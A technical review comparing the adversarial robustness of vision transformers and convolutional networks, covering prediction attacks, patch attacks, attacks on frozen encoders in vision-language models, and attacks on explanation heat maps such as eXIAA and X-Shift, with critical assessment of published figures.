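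The simplest way to bound the whole network is to multiply its layers' Lipschitz constants. Twelve layers at 14 each give about 57 trillion, even without the MLPs and residual connections, and a bound that loose is useless. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks without attention, as Kim and colleagues note. A bound on the gradient map would need the same kind of calculation for second derivatives.

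Propositions 1 and 2 also cover only plain gradients and attention weights, not other common explainers such as AttnLRP, with its relevance rules, or RISE, with its random masks. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that when one gradient-based method is fragile, others tend to be too.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how far an explanation map can move. For a ViT of ordinary size, the known upper bounds are so far above what attacks achieve that useful numbers have to come from experiments.

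## Experiments on predictions: vision transformers against convolutional networks

The simplest experiments count how often an attack changes the predicted label and ignore the heat maps. In 2021 several groups reported that ViTs resist attacks better than CNNs in such tests. Later work traced much of that advantage to differences in training, model size and the choice of attack. Among models with defences, the best ViTs and CNNs now score within a few percentage points of each other.

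### The 2021 claim

In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) attacked ten models: three plain ViTs, four hybrids with some added local processing, and three CNNs. They mostly used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every model had classified correctly. The nine attacks included the fast gradient sign method, PGD, AutoAttack and several black-box methods. They concluded that plain and hybrid ViTs are more robust than CNNs.

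The paper's own results are less clear-cut. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, every model misclassified between 98.4% and 100% of the images, and two CNNs had the lowest error rates. ResNet-50 misclassified 98.7% and ViT-B/16 misclassified 99.5%. At 1/255 the smallest ViT did best, but the ResNets still did better than ViT-B/16. An attack that alters only a few pixels had a 100% success rate on all ten models, so the researchers compared how visible the changes had to be. A milder attack, which remixes the colour channels and uses no gradients, fooled the best hybrid on 5% of images, ResNet-50 on 12%, ViT-B/16 on 15% and VGG16, an older CNN, on 33%.

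The models also differed in training data and size. The plain ViTs were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, while the CNNs were trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 has 87 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 23 million. Any advantage of the ViTs could therefore come from their data or size rather than their architecture.

CNNs did better in a further test, which saved the attacked images as JPEG files, discarding fine detail. This reduced ResNet-50's error from 98.7% to 28%, but ViT-B/16's only to 90%. When the attacker accounted for the compression, most of this advantage disappeared, with errors of 85% for ResNet-50 and 95% for ViT-B/16.

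### Matching size and training

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT of similar size (22 million parameters) whose training recipe needs no data beyond ImageNet. Both trained on the same images for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. But each kept its usual optimizer, and only DeiT-S trained with strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

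Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, which agrees with the earlier claim. But 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. At 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to 0.0%.

The comparison becomes more informative when the models have a defence. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the current model at every training step and train it on the attacked images. Bai and colleagues did this with a one-step attack at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S then had 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 26.41%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, which ViTs use, raised its accuracy under attack to 35.51%. Accuracy on unattacked images was about equal, at 67.4% for the modified ResNet-50 and 66.5% for DeiT-S.

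A fair training recipe is harder to define. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the CNN's optimizer and light augmentation, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40% to 32%. When they trained ResNet-50 with the ViT's optimizer, adversarial training collapsed. Even with its own recipe, DeiT-S reached only about 4% at first, and they had to increase the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs to reach 44% under the same short attack. Using the same recipe for both can therefore handicap one architecture, but if each has its own, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the training. The equal scores show that a CNN can match a ViT of this size and that a single activation function can account for a nine-point gap.

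The same study tested patches that covered at most 10% of the image and used textures from a fixed dictionary. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Most of this gap came from CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and combining it with another augmentation gave 52.4%.

### Attacks on a single patch

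Stronger patch attacks reverse the ranking. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-S, so augmentation cannot explain the difference between the two models. The attacker could set the pixels of one 16-by-16 patch to any value and refined them over 10,000 gradient steps. The attack changed the prediction on 61.5% of images for DeiT-S and 30.6% for ResNet-50. With two patches, which cover only about 1% of the picture, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%.

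DeiT-S handled natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, better than ResNet-50. When Gu and colleagues corrupted 96 of the 196 patches this way, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. A developer who tested only with natural corruptions would choose DeiT-S, although it is easier to fool with an adversarial patch.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack designed to target attention. The attack selects the patch that receives the most total attention from all the others in the fifth layer, then adjusts its pixels to increase both the classification error and the attention the patch receives. These two aims can conflict. Adding them together left DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, with 63% accuracy. Removing the part of the attention gradient that worked against misclassification reduced this to 19%.

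For comparison, Fu and colleagues attacked ResNets at the patch with the largest gradients. When the attack omitted its attention term, perturbing one patch reduced accuracy to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. The larger models had nearly equal accuracy, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Fu and colleagues used publicly released models, so unlike Gu and colleagues, they did not hold the training recipe constant.

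Their most useful result is that the ranking of ViTs and CNNs depends on how concentrated the attack is. They varied the attack by limiting the change to each pixel or by spreading a fixed number of altered pixels over more patches. ViTs held up better than CNNs against weak or scattered changes, but worse against strong changes packed into one patch.

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) then showed that earlier attacks had made both models look more resistant to adversarial patches than they are. Croce and Hein tried 365 positions for each image, including some where the adversarial patch overlaps four of the ViT's own patches. They ran a short attack at every position, then continued with the most promising fifth of the positions. Both models misclassified almost every image, even though the attacker changed an area of only 16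 by 16 pixels.

| Attack on undefended models | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One patch, each value changed by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% | Fu and colleagues |
| One patch, at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% | Fu and colleagues |
| One patch, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| About 200 pixels, all in one patch | 16.6% | 26.5% | Fu and colleagues |
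| About 200 pixels, anywhere in the image | 6.8% | 0.4% | Fu and colleagues |
| One patch, best of 365 positions | 0.0% | 1.2% | Croce and Hein |

Patch position matters more for a CNN than for a ViT. Gu and colleagues found that patches worked about equally well anywhere in the image against their ViTs, but mainly near the centre against the ResNets. An attacker who cannot choose where the patch appears may therefore find the ViT easier to fool. This could matter for a printed patch placed in front of a robot's camera, although these experiments edited the pixels directly.

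### How one patch affects the whole image

A convolution applies the same trained weights to every image, so an altered patch can produce large values in a CNN but cannot change how heavily neighbouring positions weight them. In a ViT, the attention weights depend on the image, so an altered patch can increase its own weight.

Suppose all 197 tokens have a score of 0, so that each receives about 0.5% of the attention. The attacker changes one patch so that its key matches the other tokens' queries and its score rises to 5. Its share becomes

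$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 196} \approx 0.43 .$$

Every token now takes 43% of its newly mixed content from that one patch. The residual connection preserves each token's old content, which limits the damage in a single layer. But the tokens entering the next layer already contain some of the altered patch's content, and that layer can spread it again. The class token receives this content both directly and through the other patches.

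The same mechanism can help when damage is accidental. If a corrupted patch no longer matches the queries, its score falls and the other tokens take little from it. Gu and colleagues saw both effects in Attention Rollout maps, with low weights on many naturally corrupted patches and high weights on adversarial ones. To compare ViTs with CNNs, they also measured gradients. The attacked patch held 2.0% of the total gradient on DeiT-S and 0.4% on ResNet-50. An even distribution would give it 0.5%. The difference is clear, but nearly all of DeiT-S's gradient still lay outside the patch, so the pictures of attention concentrating on one spot are somewhat exaggerated.

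As a remedy, Gu and colleagues proposed dividing the attention scores by a constant, called a temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the patch in the example above would receive 6% of the attention instead of 43%. Scaling the scores this way made their ViTs more resistant to adversarial patches, but they are still vulnerable because an attacker can look for a patch with a higher score.

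Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, tracked how attacks change a model's tokens from layer to layer. They used a ViT-B/16 and 500 pairs of original and attacked images. They perturbed the whole image to try to make its final class token match that of an unrelated photograph. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the original and attacked images' tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

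The layers fell into three groups:

- Layers 0 to 2: the tokens barely changed, and between 80% and 100% of the patch tokens had a similarity above 0.8.
- Layers 3 to 8: the versions drifted apart gradually, first in the output of the MLPs.
- Layers 9 to 11: the class token moved sharply away from the original and towards the target photograph, and the output of the attention operations changed a great deal.

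The class token is weaker evidence of gradual growth than the patch tokens. It starts with the same value for every image, which guarantees high similarity in the first layers, and the attack explicitly optimizes its final value. The patch tokens' starting values depend on the image. Islam and colleagues also looked at the 2% of neurons that mattered most for each image. In the later layers, up to 60–70% of these neurons were important only for the attacked version. The study has no CNN for comparison, so it doesn't show whether damage grows faster in a ViT.

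### Attacks built on another model

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested whether perturbations built on each of their models fooled the others. Perturbations generally transferred poorly between ViTs and CNNs. With two black-box methods, however, those built on ViTs often fooled CNNs, while those built on CNNs fooled ViTs much less often. The researchers suggest that perturbations built on CNNs mainly disturb local detail, to which ViTs are less sensitive. Within a family of models, transfer also fell as the models became larger.

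Testing a ViT on attacks built for a CNN can make the ViT look safer than it is. Suppose a tester builds attacked images on ResNet-50 and runs both ResNet-50 and a ViT on them. The CNN faces a white-box attack and the ViT faces a transferred one, so the ViT will probably score higher even if the two are equally fragile. The result measures how similar each target is to the model used to build the attack. A fair test requires a new attack for each model.

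For the same reason, a ViT gives some protection against an attacker who has only adversarial images built using CNNs. This protection is unlikely to last, because an attacker who suspects that the target is a ViT can download one and use it as the substitute. Fu and colleagues note that later methods have also improved transfer between ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs. Running a ViT and a CNN side by side makes the attacker's task harder, but Aldahdooh and colleagues cite an attack that fools both by combining information from the two models.

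Single-patch attacks depend more on knowledge of the model. Gu and colleagues report that black-box patches, and universal patches designed to work on many images, rarely succeed when they cover only one of a ViT's 196 patches. The high success rates in the table above therefore apply to an attacker with full access to the model.

### Models with adversarial training

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of defended models. It reports the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images. The table also includes the smaller matched pair from Bai and colleagues. ConvNeXt is a CNN modernized with ideas from transformers. All accuracies under attack are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

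| Defended model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN | 25 million | 67.4% | 35.5% | Bai and colleagues |
| DeiT-S | ViT | 22 million | 66.5% | 35.5% | Bai and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | Reznik and colleagues |
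| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | Windowed transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

The fairest comparison of large models is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which have almost the same number of parameters and similar training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images out of 1,000. ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-101 by more, but it has twice as many parameters, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule with weaker augmentation. *RobustBlack* (2024) likewise attributes the strength of the large Swin models to a combination of heavy augmentation, regularization, weight averaging and pre-training.

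Leaderboard results are also mixed. RobustBench publicly ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate lists for several datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that a modified Swin-L transformer leads the ImageNet list, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% attacked accuracy. CNNs lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have much smaller images. The top CIFAR-10 model, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% attacked accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The top CIFAR-100 model has 75.22% clean and 42.67% attacked accuracy.

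The ImageNet leader's score may be too high. The model uses MeanSparse, a modification that removes small variations inside the network after training. On CIFAR-10, a CNN with MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification, which is lower than the leading unmodified model's score. RobustBench lists a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The newest models in RobustBench date from 2024, so its rankings may also miss more recent progress.

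To find which parts of the architecture affect robustness, Croce and Hein converted a ResNet-50 into a small ConvNeXt step by step and gave each version the same short adversarial training. The ResNet-50 kept 28.1% accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255. Three changes raised this to 35.0%: a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches, the GELU activation function, and convolutions that process each channel separately in a wider network. The complete ConvNeXt reached 37.9%. None of these changes adds attention, so a CNN can gain much of its robustness from other features of modern designs.

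With longer training, the small ConvNeXt reached 46.2%, ahead of DeiT-S at 35.6% and XCiT-S, a transformer variant that also contains convolutions, at 41.7%. The transformers did better against types of attack not seen in training. When Croce and Hein limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, DeiT-S kept 40.1% accuracy, the ConvNeXt 30.6% and an ordinary ResNet-50 only 15.6%. When the attack could alter 100 pixels freely, the figures were 24.5%, 16.4% and 5.7%.

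Attention may not be the main reason for this advantage either. In the step-by-step experiment, replacing only the ResNet's first layer with one that cuts the image into patches raised accuracy under the length limit from 16.7% to 35.4%. In 2023, though, Singh, Croce and Hein found that a first stage made of several convolutions protected better against unseen attacks than the patch-cutting layer. The protection from adversarial training also carried over to attacks on single patches, where DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 14.5%, while the undefended versions kept almost none.

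### Large pretrained encoders

Many current systems add a small task-specific component to a large pretrained ViT, such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, or CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Developers usually freeze the ViT, leaving its parameters unchanged, so a perturbation that disrupts its output can affect every system built on it. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents an attack of this kind that needs no knowledge of the final task.

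*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested a small DINOv2 encoder and PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images and uses SigLIP as its encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the original CLIP encoder with FARE, an adversarially trained version, inside LLaVA, a model similar to PaliGemma.

| Encoder and task | Budget | Clean score | Attacked score | Source |
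|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| DINOv2, image classification | 3/255 | 94.9 | 0.0 | Belousov and colleagues |
| DINOv2, image retrieval | 3/255 | 84.5 | 0.5 | Belousov and colleagues |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma, yes/no questions | 3/255 | 95.9 | 71.0 | Belousov and colleagues |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma, open questions | 3/255 | 77.1 | 32.7 | Belousov and colleagues |
| CLIP in LLaVA, general-knowledge questions | 4/255 | 56.3 | 11.7 | *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* |
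| FARE in LLaVA, general-knowledge questions | 4/255 | 52.4 | 30.4 | *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* |

The scores for different tasks are not directly comparable. A random answer to a yes/no question is right about half the time, and the attack on SigLIP only pushed the encoder's output away from its original value. An attack on the whole system that aimed for wrong answers might do more damage. Even so, large-scale pre-training clearly does not protect DINOv2 from a white-box attack. There appear to be no comparable figures yet for its successor, DINOv3.

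In other experiments, DINOv2 seemed unusually robust to visible changes to images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with coloured masks, pasted objects, changes of style and other alterations. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%, and the largest SigLIP models came close. A tenfold increase in model size went with a failure rate about 13 points lower, and a tenfold increase in training data with one only about 3 points lower. These tests resemble those with natural corruption, in which ViTs also did well. None of them searched for the worst change to a particular image, so they are weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

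In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), the strongest attacks on a detector of AI-generated images succeeded at most 62% of the time when the detector used DINOv2. The paper credits DINOv2's stable features, but DINOv2 failed completely in the classification test, which suggests that the task and the attack matter as much. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv2 under PGD, all with the same defence, and the smallest was the most robust. Larger encoders are therefore not always safer, although Zimmerli and colleagues found that they tended to be against visible alterations.

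Developers who cannot retrain an encoder can alter its input. Belousov and colleagues reduced each colour channel to three levels, spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, then blurred the result. This defence raised DINOv2's classification accuracy from 0.4% to 79.6% under an attack designed to survive such processing, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 90.8%. The researchers report that the defence also held against attackers who knew about it. That is encouraging, although stronger adaptive attacks have often defeated input transformations, as with JPEG compression in the 2021 tests.

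### Choosing between the two architectures

For undefended models, the evidence does not support choosing a ViT as protection against attacks. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, a white-box attacker can defeat either type almost every time. The architectures differ mainly when the attacker faces tighter limits. A ViT is the better choice against very small or scattered changes and accidental damage, while a CNN is better against a strong patch that the attacker cannot place freely. An attack built using a CNN may fail on a ViT, but a developer cannot assume that the attacker will use a CNN.

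For defended models, the training method and model size matter more to robustness than whether the model uses attention. Large transformers have a slight lead on ImageNet, and smaller ones have a clearer advantage against some unfamiliar attacks. Defending either type of model usually lowers its clean accuracy. Across the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture.

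High accuracy under AutoAttack also does not mean that a model recognizes objects as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their defended models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a model disagree with one of the others, each of the four models matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is chance level. The other participants' majority choice matched individual people's choices about 86% of the time. The two transformers did no better than the two CNNs.

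## Experiments on explanations: random noise and deliberate attack

An attacker can also change the heat map without changing the predicted label. Heat maps change even without an attacker, because cameras add noise and software resizes and compresses images. An explanation attack is a new problem only if it changes the map more than these ordinary disturbances do, so tests with random noise provide the baseline.

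### Stability under random noise

The broadest such test is the benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues released in August 2026. They ran eight pretrained models (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six later transformer designs) on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the Max-Sensitivity of 13 explainers. Lower scores mean steadier maps. Two of the explainers, Grad-CAM++ and VarGrad, are new to this report. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting every position in a feature map separately. VarGrad shows the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, whereas SmoothGrad shows the mean.

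| Explainer (average Max-Sensitivity) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Saliency | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
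| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | – | – |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – |

Grad-CAM++ gave the most stable maps on ResNet-50 and the least stable on ViT-B/16. Other explainers also changed rank. For the eleven that run on both networks, the average scores have a rank correlation of −0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so an explainer's stability on the CNN did not predict its stability on the ViT. Nishankar and colleagues compared rankings for localization, which is how often a map's highest point falls on the object, and found an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks.

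The two most stable explainers on ViT-B/16, Rollout and RISE, also produced the flattest maps. On the benchmark's measure of concentration, 0 means that every pixel has the same score, and values near 1 mean that a few pixels hold almost all of the total score. RISE scored 0.02 and Rollout 0.13, compared with 0.64 for saliency. Rollout's stability therefore comes partly from how little its scores vary across the image.

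### Outliers and Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ is so unstable on ViT-B/16 probably because of a division. For each position (i, j) of a feature map A, it computes a weight from higher derivatives of the class score:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 F_c}{\partial A_{ij}^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 F_c}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 F_c}{\partial A_{ij}^3}} .$$

Suppose the second derivative is 1. If the sum in the denominator is −1.9, the weight is 10. At −1.99 it is 100, and at −2.01 it is −100. A tiny change in the image can therefore turn a large positive weight into a large negative one. Nishankar and colleagues argue that such near-cancellations are common in a ViT, where every patch affects the class score through the same softmax and the sum mixes many terms of different sign. With windowed attention, fewer terms enter the sum. Their scores on Swin-B, which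 uses windowed attention, fit this explanation, since Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are almost equally stable there. The EfficientViT results fit less well, because the two methods also score alike on that model even though its linear attention connects all positions.

The averages exaggerate the instability. In a second run on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had an average score of 18.1 on ViT-B/16 but a median of 2.03. One image scored 523 and accounts for about a third of the average, and on 12 images the method returned a constant map. The median on ResNet-50 was 0.19. For a typical photograph, Grad-CAM++ was therefore about eleven times less stable on the ViT, while the averages in the table differ by a factor of ninety. The spike for VarGrad on Swin-B also comes from a few images. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that noise pushes tokens across the borders of Swin's attention windows.

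The second run, which used a different implementation, also changed the result for ordinary Grad-CAM. Its average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27, while its average on ResNet-50 stayed close to 0.3. Grad-CAM is therefore either seven times less stable on the ViT or about equally stable on both models, depending on the software. The finding about Grad-CAM++ holds in both implementations, but the paper's broader conclusion that class activation maps are fragile on ViTs with global attention depends partly on the first run's numbers.

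### Steady maps that explain little

A steady map that points to the object can still be worthless as an explanation. In their HiLRP paper of September 2026, Nishankar and colleagues report that a bell-shaped map, centred on the picture and identical for every image, scores near the maximum on the localization test. It scores well because photographs in the usual collections tend to have a large object in the centre.

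The same caution applies to HiLRP's own localization score on EfficientViT-B2, which is 0.97 against 0.55 for Grad-CAM. To conserve relevance on windowed and linear-attention designs, the method divides each network into four kinds of operation (linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalizations and rearrangements) and gives each kind its own rule. A correct total shows that no relevance was lost, but not that every pixel received the right share.

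The two papers share a lead author but explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT differently. The HiLRP paper attributes it to the lack of a spatial feature map at the end of the network. The benchmark paper found a 7 by 7 map there and attributes the failure to its signal, which is spread much more evenly than in Swin. The second explanation is more credible because it is supported by a measurement.

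Factory inspection provides an example of explanation maps that are stable but contain little information. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four small networks to recognize defect patterns on silicon wafers from 64-by-64-pixel maps of working and failing chips. They then ran a perturbation test, setting pixels to zero in order from the highest-ranked down. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so a lower value means a more faithful explanation map. As a control, they also removed pixels in random order.

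| Model and explainer | Pixels set to zero | Random order, set to zero | Pixels blurred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-Tiny, Rollout | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.48 | – |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-121 (a CNN), Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Grad-CAM was no more faithful than a random ranking on the ViT or on either of the two CNNs, so the result is not evidence of a special weakness in transformers. The ViT result may also have a trivial cause. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the network's last layer, which may have left the method without a gradient, and an example in the paper shows a blank map.

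On the ResNet, Grad-CAM produced nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. The maps were still stable under small rotations, shifts and added noise, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for Rollout on the ViT. A stability test alone would not have distinguished the two methods.

Rollout's advantage depends on how the test removes pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, Rollout fell from first to third of the four pairs they compared. Zero is a natural choice for wafer maps, where it marks positions without a chip, but other images have no such value. On photographs of manufactured goods, with pretrained models, Rollout scored worst of the four even when pixels were set to zero. RISE was far more faithful than every other explainer on the wafers, with scores between 0.09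 and 0.13, but it also did poorly on the photographs.

### The first explanation attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that small, deliberately chosen perturbations could change a CNN's attribution map substantially without changing its prediction. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues gave the attacker control over the new map. In outline, their attack minimizes

$$\|M(x+\delta) - M_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|^2 ,$$

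where M is the attribution map, M_target is a map of the attacker's choosing, and γ sets the penalty for disturbing the model's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target and the second holds the prediction in place.

Both attacks are white-box and take many small steps. Other researchers altered the model itself, for example by training a network to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps. A developer could use such attacks to deceive an auditor, but an outsider who can only submit images cannot carry them out. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) argue that these requirements explain why explanation attacks have received little attention, and they propose an attack that requires much less.

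### An attack without access to the model's parameters

The eXIAA attacker sees only the model's predictions and heat maps, and needs other photographs to run through the same system. A service that returns a numerical heat map with every prediction would provide enough access.

The attack begins with the class that the model ranks second for the target image. For a photograph of a dog, this might be "cat". From the collection, the attacker picks a cat photograph that the model classifies with very high confidence, asks for its heat map, and keeps the pixel values with the highest scores. The attacker then blends those values into the dog photograph at the same positions:

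$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x} ,$$

where x is a pixel value in the original and x̄ the corresponding value in the cat photograph. With α = 0.06, a value of 100 becomes 106 if the cat photograph has 200 there, and no value can move by more than 15 of the 255 brightness steps. All other pixels stay as they were. The whole attack takes a single step and involves no search for a worst case.

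Pesce and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with a pretrained ResNet-18, a small CNN, and a ViT-B/16. They divided the sum of the absolute changes in the heat map by the total of the original map, so 0% means no change and values can exceed 100%. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise at a matching setting. One of their three explainers, DeepLIFT SHAP, compares the network's internal signals with those for a set of baseline images and averages the results. The table gives the results for α = 0.06 when the attacker blends in the top 20% of positively scored values.

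| Explainer | ResNet-18, noise | ResNet-18, attack | ViT-B/16, noise | ViT-B/16, attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Saliency | 58% | 69% | 49% | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | 63% | 72% | 33% | 77% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 58% | 67% | 69% | 129% |

The model's confidence in its original label changed by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. On ResNet-18, the attack changed the explanations little more than noise did. At the weakest setting, it changed Integrated Gradients by 14%, less than the 18% change from noise. On the ViT, the attack changed the explanations much more than noise did for every explainer. Even at the weakest setting, it changed Integrated Gradients by 12%, compared with 4% for noise. The ViT's predictions were about as steady as ResNet-18's under attack and steadier under noise, so the robustness of its predictions did not extend to its explanations.

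Part of the attack's advantage over noise may come from the size of the change, since the attacked images were less similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, than the noisy ones were. The score also measures how much the heat map changed but not where the new highlights lie, so it doesn't show whether a radiologist or engineer would draw a different conclusion from the map. Average confidence is an incomplete check on the prediction, because some images' labels can switch even when the average changes little. Even so, the result considerably lowers the requirements for an attack, since someone with no gradients and one attempt can disturb a ViT's heat map more than noise does.

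### Attacks on the heat maps of vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP come with a different kind of heat map. CLIP labels an image by comparing the vector of its class token with vectors for short texts, such as "bench" or "cat". To show where the bench is, users often compare each patch's own vector z_p with the text vector t and display the similarity

$$s_p = z_p \cdot t, \qquad \|z_p\| = \|t\| = 1 .$$

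The prediction thus comes from the class token, and the heat map comes from the patch vectors. An attacker can exploit this by changing the patch vectors while leaving the class token nearly unchanged.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, exploit it with an attack called X-Shift. The attacker chooses a misleading text, for example "ground" for a picture of a bench. The main part of the loss rewards a high similarity between that text and the K patches that match it best, and a low similarity for the remaining patches:

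$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{p \in \text{top } K} s_p \;+\; \frac{\beta}{P-K}\sum_{p \notin \text{top } K} s_p ,$$

where P is the number of patches and β balances the two sums. Further terms keep the class token close to the original label, make every patch prefer the misleading text to other labels, and concentrate the map on a few patches. After each step, the attack keeps only the largest pixel changes.

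Babadi and Karimipour describe the attacker as having "grey-box" access because the attack does not modify the model or use its training data. But the attack needs gradients through the image encoder, which makes it white-box in practice. An attacker can easily compute these gradients for CLIP, whose weights are public, but a system with a private encoder would be harder to attack.

The experiments tested three CLIP encoders on three collections of everyday photographs. The table shows the intersection over union between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, so lower values mean a larger shift.

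| Photographs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Two equally large sets of patches with an overlap of 0.49 have about two thirds of their members in common. At 0.87, they share about 93%. The attack therefore displaced roughly a third of the top patches on ImageNet and very few on Flickr30k. The paper's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate these maps "arbitrarily" is much stronger than these results support.

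The evidence that predictions survive is also weaker than it looks. On ImageNet, no label's probability changed by more than 0.004. But in a comparison on single MS-COCO images, the fast gradient sign method changed the predicted label while moving no probability by more than 0.0016, so the probabilities in these tests are evidently close enough together for tiny changes to matter. That comparison also checked the predicted label directly, and X-Shift left it unchanged on both encoders with a budget of 4/255.

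That comparison gave the ordinary prediction attacks a budget of 128/255, 32 times X-Shift's 4/255. They moved the heat maps further than X-Shift did but also changed the labels. Random noise of 4/255 would have been a more useful control, because it would have shown how much of the shift required a deliberate attack.

Babadi and Karimipour removed terms from the loss to find out which ones shift the explanation map. They conclude that the main explanation term drives the shift, but their results suggest the opposite. The overlap was 0.79 with the full loss, 0.82 with the explanation term alone, and 0.72 without it, so the map shifted most when that term was missing. This is likely because the remaining loss still included the term that pushes every patch toward the misleading text, which also changes the map. The experiment therefore doesn't show which term developers need to defend against.

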